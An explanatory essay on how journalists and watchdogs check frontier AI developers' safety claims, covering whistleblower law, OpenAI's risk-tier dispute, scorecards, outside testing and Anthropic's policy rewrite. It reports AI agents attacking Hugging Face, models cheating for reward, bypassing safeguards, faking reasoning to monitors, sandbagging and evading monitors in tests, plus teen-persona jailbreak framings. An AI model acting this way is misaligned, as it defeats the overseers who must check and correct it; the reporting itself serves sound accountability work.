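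The letter contained few details. In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the journalist Casey Newton found only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the paper that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. Newton sympathised with the signatories but criticised them for not connecting their general fears to particular products and decisions.

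The signatories said their contracts prevented them from giving details. That may well have been true, but outsiders can't tell whether someone is silent because of a contract or because they have nothing more to say.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Since January 2026, California's transparency law for frontier developers, SB 53, has protected some of these disclosures through a new whistleblower chapter in the state's employment code. The California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025) bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers, and from punishing those who do. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also give them a way to report anonymously inside the company.

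The protection applies only if employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *California § 1107* (2025) defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The protection mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks. Other employees still have California's older protection for people who report lawbreaking, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that all these rules apply only to employment contracts under Californian law.

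SB 53 would have done little for the three people who spoke to the Washington Post about GPT-4o, because it doesn't protect disclosures to journalists and because their colleagues expected the model to pass. They would have a stronger case today if they took the attorney general proof that the company had broken its own safety framework, since SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, welcome the new rights but argue that the law puts a heavy burden on employees, who have to identify the risks themselves.

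People with a professional connection to an AI provider can report breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously, and attach documents, through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. EU law has protected them against retaliation for these reports since 2 August 2026, the date given in eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. It can also protect someone who goes public, such as when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act on a report.

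Official reporting channels may give regulators more evidence without any more of it reaching readers. An employee who can safely report a concern to an attorney general has less reason to risk calling a reporter, and the attorney general does not have to publish the report.

### Meta's chatbot rules

The strongest case so far based on an internal document concerns safeguards rather than testing. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child's attractiveness, although it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. A chatbot could also help a user argue that Black people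 are less intelligent than white people, and make false claims about a living public figure if it added that the claims were untrue.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. According to the document, the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples involving children were mistaken and conflicted with Meta's policies, and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He conceded that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta left in place other passages that Reuters had questioned, and declined to provide the revised document. Two weeks later it said it was training its chatbots to avoid having romantic conversations with teenagers or discussing self-harm with them.

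Once Meta had confirmed that the text was authentic, the source's motives hardly mattered. A leaker with a grudge could have held back a page that made the rules look better, but Meta could then have published it. The list of approvals also made it hard to blame the passages on a careless junior employee.

The document is weaker evidence of what happened to users. It described the answers Meta's reviewers should accept, with a note that these were not necessarily ideal. A reporter would need conversation records or tests of the product to find out how often chatbots flirted with children. Outsiders would need the same evidence to check whether Meta fixed the problem, since they have only the company's statement that it changed the wording.

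### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that, months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times had seen messages from the exchange. The two employees, whom it didn't name, said that OpenAI added no security measures in response. The Indian newspaper DT Next carried the story as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

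OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security. The Times also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, a conflict of interest that matters to readers but doesn't discredit the emails.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) later supported the employees on one point. The company wrote that it now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. It listed this among the changes since the attack, which suggests that its monitoring had been less complete before.

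The emails are better evidence than the GPT-4o complaints, because the employees wrote them before anyone knew what would happen, and the harm that followed was related to their warning. Even so, reporters found them by looking into an accident after it happened. Staff at a large company probably raise many concerns about harms that never happen, and nobody leaks those emails afterwards. To judge how badly the executives erred, we would need to know how many similar warnings they had received and how this one compared. It is also uncertain whether closer monitoring would have stopped the agents in time.

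### Researchers' doubts about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. It cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026). A Ukrainian account, Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), reports that some of these sources were inside the two companies and others outside.

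The sources described two main problems. First, developers train these models by rewarding success at tasks, and more capable models had become better at cheating to get the reward, even when that meant bypassing a safeguard. Second, researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to see what it was doing, but the newest models revealed less of it and sometimes gave false reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to control.

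Some of those inside the debate thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. A middle option was to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack supports this, since it involved models that OpenAI had not released. The spokesperson added that Anthropic was willing to slow down or hold a model back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company had announced that it would stop releasing models.

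More than two dozen sources are good evidence that serious doubts exist inside both companies, but it is hard to judge from them how common those doubts are. The companies employ thousands of people, and a reporter working on such a story is more likely to hear from the worried ones. Some employees also feared that their leaders would put profits before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that Axios neither named these employees nor printed a response from executives to that particular charge.

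Other evidence makes the doubts more credible. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed a public letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, so their signatures don't show that they would block a particular release. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam had said openly in September that models were getting better at telling when people were watching them, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026). Six days before the Axios report, OpenAI had written that during research it could not yet fully rely on a model's alignment (its tendency to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm.

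Fortune (2026) noted that some sceptics still suspect such warnings are advertising. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, rejected that view. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had left before any of his shares vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Given that sacrifice, he was probably sincere, but he could still be wrong about the future.

Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear to him in private than to the press, a remark quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. If they are right, anonymous interviews may reveal more of what researchers think than their public statements do. Establishing what the models did in those internal tests would still require the test records.

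A few outsiders may soon see some of those records. In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations assess its models from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the findings, according to the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

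## How do outsiders check what developers claim?

Most critics have only what a frontier developer has made public, without leaked files or access to the engineers who ran its tests, so they compare the developer's documents with one another or try out its models. Comparing documents takes few resources, and any reader can repeat the work, but it mainly shows whether a company did what it promised in writing. Testing a model gives direct evidence of how it behaves, if the tester has access to the right version.

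### What SB 53 requires

Until 2026, an American developer that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. California's SB 53, the transparency law that also protects some whistleblowers, now requires major developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and make no misleading statements about whether they comply (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising the catastrophic-risk assessments they made under the framework. A system card can serve as this report. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

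SB 53 lets companies decide most of what they promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that accused OpenAI in February 2026 and again in September of breaking the law, told Nolan that it requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its own choice and be honest about it, and lets the company change the plan as needed. A critic who finds that a company broke its promise may therefore also have found that it broke the law, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less.

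### The missing risk tiers

The September accusation came from comparing a promise with three system cards. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet the requirements of SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as election interference; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

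*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in every category. The Midas Project found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview (June), GPT-5.6 (July) and GPT-6 Astra (September), and counted at least three violations. The group stressed loss of control because OpenAI itself had been warning about that danger since its agents broke into Hugging Face.

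OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it published its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which contains the High and Critical levels. It called that framework the foundation of its approach, and said the newer one explained how its practices matched particular legal requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does use the older framework, and rates the model as the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. By 29 September OpenAI had logged six revisions to the card, and none of the log entries mentions risk tiers.

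OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is less definite than Fortune's summary of it. Only three of the four categories have a table of tiers. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to watch for misuse after release. The framework also doesn't assign particular safeguards to each tier, although Fortune reported that it did. OpenAI promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", which could give it wide discretion.

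Other passages are firmer and support the Midas Project's argument. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It also says it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it did this for Astra, it should have had tiers to report.

Readers lost very little information about cybersecurity. The framework's Tier 3 describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI explains Astra's Critical rating in nearly the same words, so anyone can match the two labels.

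Loss of control is harder to check because the Preparedness Framework has no category for it, as the Midas Project pointed out, but the Astra card does contain relevant evidence. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Overall, it was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions.

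Those findings could place Astra in more than one tier. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, and at Tier 3 monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out evasion. It is unclear whether a model that "sometimes" evades the monitors belongs at Tier 2 or below it. OpenAI was in the best position to answer, because it had the test records and had written the definitions. It had described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, which partly excuses not applying them, but it should still have told readers whether it had tried.

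### What a legal breach would require

One possible explanation for the missing tiers is that OpenAI never assigned them. In that case, the state would have to show that the framework required tiers for these models despite the words "where appropriate and practicable".

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately and left them out of its system cards. It says in the framework that it records its assessments in a model report, which it equates with SB 53's transparency report, and that it publishes details in system cards "or in other reporting". A tier missing from a system card could therefore appear elsewhere, but it would have to be somewhere public, because the law requires developers to publish the transparency report. OpenAI could still argue that its Preparedness ratings summarised the same assessment under different names.

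The state could also claim that OpenAI misled the public about its compliance. That claim looks like the hardest to win, because SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and a statement based on a plausible reading of a vague clause would probably qualify.

Watchdog groups can't bring any of these cases, because only the attorney general can seek the penalties. His office has shown interest in OpenAI, but mainly over the Hugging Face breach. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation of that breach and broader monitoring of whether the AI industry complies with California law.

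California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit makes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The second claim accuses OpenAI of misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, which is close to the Midas Project's concerns. But no official finding on the missing tiers has come to light, and no court has ruled on the lawsuit.

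### The earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards at that rating against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group's first accusation was that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

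OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". Nolan explains that the company had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report it released with the model, stating that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

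In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the Midas Project's evidence. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could hardly be certain that the new one lacked autonomy.

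Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler each checked the wording and found nothing ambiguous in it. All three were already critical of the company, but anyone can easily check their reading because the documents are public.

The Midas Project's best argument was that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. This holds whichever reading is correct, because OpenAI either broke a clear rule or interpreted an unclear one in its own favour in the safety report for the model at issue. Neither shows that the model was dangerous. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

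Three months later, OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework still applies inside the company, and OpenAI says it includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If OpenAI breaks a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, a critic will probably have a weaker legal case than the Midas Project had in February.

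### When a company changes the promise

Anthropic made a similar move before OpenAI did. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher writes that the compliance framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 Anthropic also removed the voluntary policy's central commitment, which was to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

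Anyone who compares the versions can see what Anthropic dropped, but no rule stopped the company from dropping it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 academic assessment, found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification. It adds that observers can't easily tell a weaker commitment from a sensible correction without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

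Holden Karnofsky, one of the policy's original designers, defended the new version. He said the old one had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting a capability could force a costly slowdown. He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. His account still gives critics a reason to look hardest at models that a company places just below a threshold.

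Outsiders can check a developer's claim most easily when it includes a number. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. Anyone could spot the discrepancy, because xAI had published both the limit and the score. xAI answered that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. A score that close raises suspicion, but it doesn't prove that anyone adjusted the model or the test to pass.

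### Late safety reports

Critics can sometimes show that a developer documented a model late just by comparing dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish its six-page model card until the middle of April, about three weeks later. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, told TechCrunch that the card contained minimal information and had arrived too late for anyone to verify Google's safety claims before people were using the model.

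Google said the March version was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. That defence depends on what counts as a release. For judging the risk, the important date is when the public could start using the model, whatever its label. The delay is weaker evidence about the testing itself, because a company can test on time and write up the results late. But it left outsiders with nothing to check during the weeks when a warning would have been most useful.

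A later dispute was about which model Google had tested. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons at length before answering. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities" or a material rise in performance. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later said that it had also run further tests and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

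A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The timing makes this plausible, but a model can also score much higher because it has longer to think. Only Google's records could show which model Deep Think was using. The complaint that Google should have published the extra results doesn't depend on the answer, because a rise of more than 50 percentage points is hard to call immaterial.

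### The OpenAI Files

Other groups look for a pattern across many documents instead of one contradiction. The best-known collection is "The OpenAI Files", which the Midas Project and another watchdog, the Tech Oversight Project, published in June 2025. It combined legal complaints, social media posts, press reports and open letters about OpenAI's leadership, governance and culture. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, notes that much of the material was already public. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

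A collection like this can show that people who left at different times made similar complaints. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a safety team at OpenAI, wrote when he left in 2024 that safety had taken "a back seat to shiny products". Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left in 2020 and went on to run Anthropic, had also criticised OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

A reader may count the same evidence twice. In Nolan's article, the criticisms by the Amodeis and by two other executives, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, all come from the work of one journalist, Karen Hao. The criticisms may still be right, but their accuracy depends on her sources, and reprinting them doesn't make them more reliable.

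The Files were also mostly about whether OpenAI's leaders deserved trust. That may affect how much weight a reader gives the company's assurances, but it can't show whether a model passed a particular test.

### Scorecards

Scorecards apply the same questions to several companies, which makes it easier to see when one developer publishes less than another. Their results depend heavily on what the graders chose to reward.

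The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from AI, gives companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company scored above a D in what the institute calls existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling very powerful AI. These grades are expert opinions, and a different panel might have given higher ones.

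Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index gives developers one point for each of 100 items they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney scored 14 each.

In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI received a point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. The point is for disclosure, so to find out whether GPTBot stays off websites that block it, someone would have to examine those websites' logs.

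*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an academic assessment, scored the promises in companies' safety frameworks against risk-management standards. The median scores were 16 per cent for identifying risks, 17 per cent for analysing and evaluating them, 20 per cent for governance and 21 per cent for treating risks (reducing them to an acceptable level). The researchers cautioned that some of the practices they looked for in risk analysis may not exist yet. A low score there might therefore reflect an immature field as well as a careless company.

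None of these scores can be converted into another. A developer's openness doesn't show whether its model is safe, and a developer could write an excellent framework and ignore it. All three scores depend on what companies disclose. When a company says nothing, graders can't tell whether it is hiding good work or has done none, so they usually give it a low mark. This is a reasonable way to encourage disclosure, but it makes a low mark poor evidence of what the company does in private.

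### Testing a chatbot as an ordinary user

Once a model is public, critics can test it themselves instead of relying on documents. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that monitors online platforms, published a test of ChatGPT called "Fake Friend". Its researchers opened accounts as three invented 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders, and drugs and alcohol. When the chatbot refused, they could often get an answer by claiming that the information was for a presentation or a friend.

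The researchers then sent 60 such prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for software developers and collected 1,200 responses. They classified 53 per cent as harmful. Some responses contained dieting plans or advice on hiding drug use.

The test showed that the safeguards failed often, under conditions a curious teenager could reproduce. The 53 per cent figure does not measure how often teenagers received harmful answers, because the group chose prompts likely to produce them, and other prompts would have given a different rate. The 1,200 responses also came from only 60 questions, so the sample covered fewer situations than its size suggests. The developer interface may lack protections that OpenAI adds to the ChatGPT app, so the figure is a less certain measure of the product teenagers use.

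OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures in the Astra card, which reports tests of how the model treats users under 18 on topics including self-harm, eating disorders and restricted goods. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. But OpenAI built the tests from unusually difficult conversations, and it tells readers not to treat the results as estimates of how often failures occur in normal use.

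An outside group could repeat the "Fake Friend" prompts on Astra to check whether the improvement is real. The test would be most informative if the group published the prompts, the full responses and the rules for classifying them, so that OpenAI or others could dispute individual judgements. Such tests are also good at catching errors that a developer has no reason to look for. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the original run. OpenAI announced the mistake itself and may also have found it, but a reader with only the card would have had little chance of noticing it.

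Even when a model is public, outsiders can only partly replicate a developer's tests. The developer can change the model or its safeguards at any time, so the same test may give a different result a month later, and nobody outside will know what changed. Outsiders also test the whole product, including filters that may block a request before it reaches the model. OpenAI ran some of its own safety tests on Astra without those protections. If an outsider gets a better result than the card reports, the model may be safer than OpenAI measured, or the filters may have blocked the harmful requests.

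### Tests that need the developer's permission

Testing a model before its release, or without its filters, requires the company's cooperation. Governments have some advantages over other outside testers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, arranges early access with developers and has staff who specialise in dangerous capabilities. In November 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published the results of their joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. The testers got around the built-in safeguards in most cases, using publicly known tricks.

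No campaign group could have tested that model so early. The institutes cautioned that their time and resources were limited. Anthropic also gave them access voluntarily and could have refused. A good result from such a test is stronger evidence than a company's own claim, but only for the version and the dangers that the testers examined.

OpenAI gave deeper access to four organisations in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, thezvi reports. They will look for signs that training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, and test whether the company would notice if a model did so. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at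 tasks. METR can choose its own priorities within that run.

The agreements determine what the outside groups investigate as well as what they can access. METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour than the one OpenAI accepted for this phase. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

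thezvi supports the project but argues that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If he is right, the people with the best access won't be answering the question the Midas Project asked. A team inside the company could find out in an afternoon whether anyone had assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier.

Some models can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, a newer problem that affects every tester, however good their access. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, which discusses the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, says that model showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. A failed test is still evidence of something the model can do, but a model that passes may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. More computing time or a larger sample won't settle which is the case. The best remaining evidence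 may be records of what the model did in ordinary use, which the developer holds.

### When critics and companies demand each other's records

A court order can force a developer to hand over records that no tester would see. California's attorney general has tried subpoenas, but he says in his complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, that they produced little: public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state also argues that nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because the company hasn't been open about them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

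OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and would continue to share information with the attorney general. A plaintiff has an incentive to describe a defendant as obstructive, so the complaint alone doesn't show how much OpenAI withheld. If the case proceeds, a judge can decide which records the state is entitled to see.

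Companies can use subpoenas against their critics too. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project for its communications with journalists, lawmakers, former OpenAI employees and other advocacy groups, according to the group's Johnston in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Encode received a similar demand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were part of the company's legal dispute with Elon Musk and were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or links to competitors. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a simple question about whether Musk funded his group.

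OpenAI had a legitimate interest in knowing whether a rival was behind the criticism, but the demand as Johnston described it went well beyond funding. Former employees have good reason not to write to a watchdog if they learn it may have to hand over their messages. Without their help, The Midas Project could still compare published documents, but it would have more trouble finding out why they differed.

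## How is a release policy covered while it is being decided?

Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the company's general releases in an essay on 30 November 2026, and Scripps News reported it the same day. Coverage at the policy stage often starts with a company announcing its own plan.

Reporters look for people to explain or dispute a proposed release policy. The company's executives know the most about an unreleased model and gain the most from favourable coverage. Officials may have seen the model in advance, but they often ask for anonymity or don't reply. People at rival companies understand the technology but have competing products to sell. Independent experts have fewer conflicts of interest, but many know only what the company has announced.

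Stories written while a release policy is being decided mix factual claims, forecasts and claims about motive, which need different treatment. Somebody can check whether a model found a particular software bug, even if it takes months. Readers can't judge a forecast of how soon rivals will match the model until that time has passed. It may never be clear whether a company issued a warning to protect people or to attract customers.

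### Anthropic rewrites its safety policy

After Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Semafor described the pledge as a "binary trigger" under which the company would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, understood the pledge similarly.

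In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, Williams and Freund compared the versions of Anthropic's policy. They found that the old pledge was less binding than Anthropic had let people believe. From the second version onwards, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection.

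They also found that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future models. For example, its promise to protect future models from theft by state-backed hackers had become a recommendation to the whole industry.

In an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, though the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, so an outsider would struggle to prove that it had broken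 the promise.

Anyone with both documents can check these points. Anthropic's main reason for the change was a forecast that less careful developers would set the pace if Anthropic paused alone, though it admitted that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Another reason, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the post announcing the new version, was that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't establish that the risk was high. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), relaying TIME's story, reported that Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed an early draft, thought Anthropic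 was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind.

Some coverage hinted at a different motive. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reported the rewrite alongside a dispute with the Pentagon. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic until that Friday to allow unrestricted military use of its technology or risk losing a government contract. The article offers no evidence that the deadline caused the rewrite. The rewritten policy deals with catastrophic risk, and Anthropic has a separate usage policy for other concerns. The timing was reason to ask the company whether the two events were connected, but it doesn't show that they were.

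The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought this explanation left a lot out but didn't seem wrong. Williams and Freund write that their first reaction, which is what a reporter on deadline usually gets from an expert, was "rather negative" and became more positive as they studied the text. They came to value the addition of regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and of a public list of safety goals.

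Anthropic had revised the February text four more times by 8 July, according to the changelog in a later edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Williams and Freund noticed that the rewritten policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously kept under "active assessment". Six weeks later, on 7 April, the company restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing its hacking ability. It offered the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar capabilities.

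Anthropic claimed in its announcement of this programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine.

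The maintainers of all three programs had already repaired these flaws, so specialists could examine them. For many of the rest, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from its descriptions of the flaws. Once Anthropic releases a description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the description hasn't changed since April. The hashes don't show how serious the flaws are or how often the model raised a false alarm. The figure of "thousands" therefore depended on Anthropic's own count.

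Most of the early detail about Mythos came from Anthropic. In *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Axios quoted only two people by name: Amodei and Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities. Spokespeople for two government bodies that Anthropic had briefed didn't immediately respond. An anonymous source told Axios that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, also for release to a small group of companies.

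Graham predicted that other companies would release models with similar capabilities in six to 18 months. He also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available, which makes it less accurate to describe the company as postponing a release, as some stories did.

Mint was more explicit than most about whom to believe. Its article cautioned that Anthropic had built the model and run the tests, and stood to benefit if people thought the model brilliant. It then gave two reasons to take Anthropic's claims seriously. One was how grave they were, which is a reason to investigate them but doesn't make them more likely to be true. The other was that leading software companies had joined the project, including Google, which competes with Anthropic in AI.

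The partners' participation is better evidence, because they had access to the model and some had used it for several weeks. A competitor also has little reason to help Anthropic advertise. But joining was cheap, since Anthropic was covering up to $100 million of usage, and a company might want a good bug-finder whether or not it was too dangerous for the public. The partners' decision supports the claim that Mythos Preview was useful for security work, but it is much weaker evidence that wider access would have caused harm.

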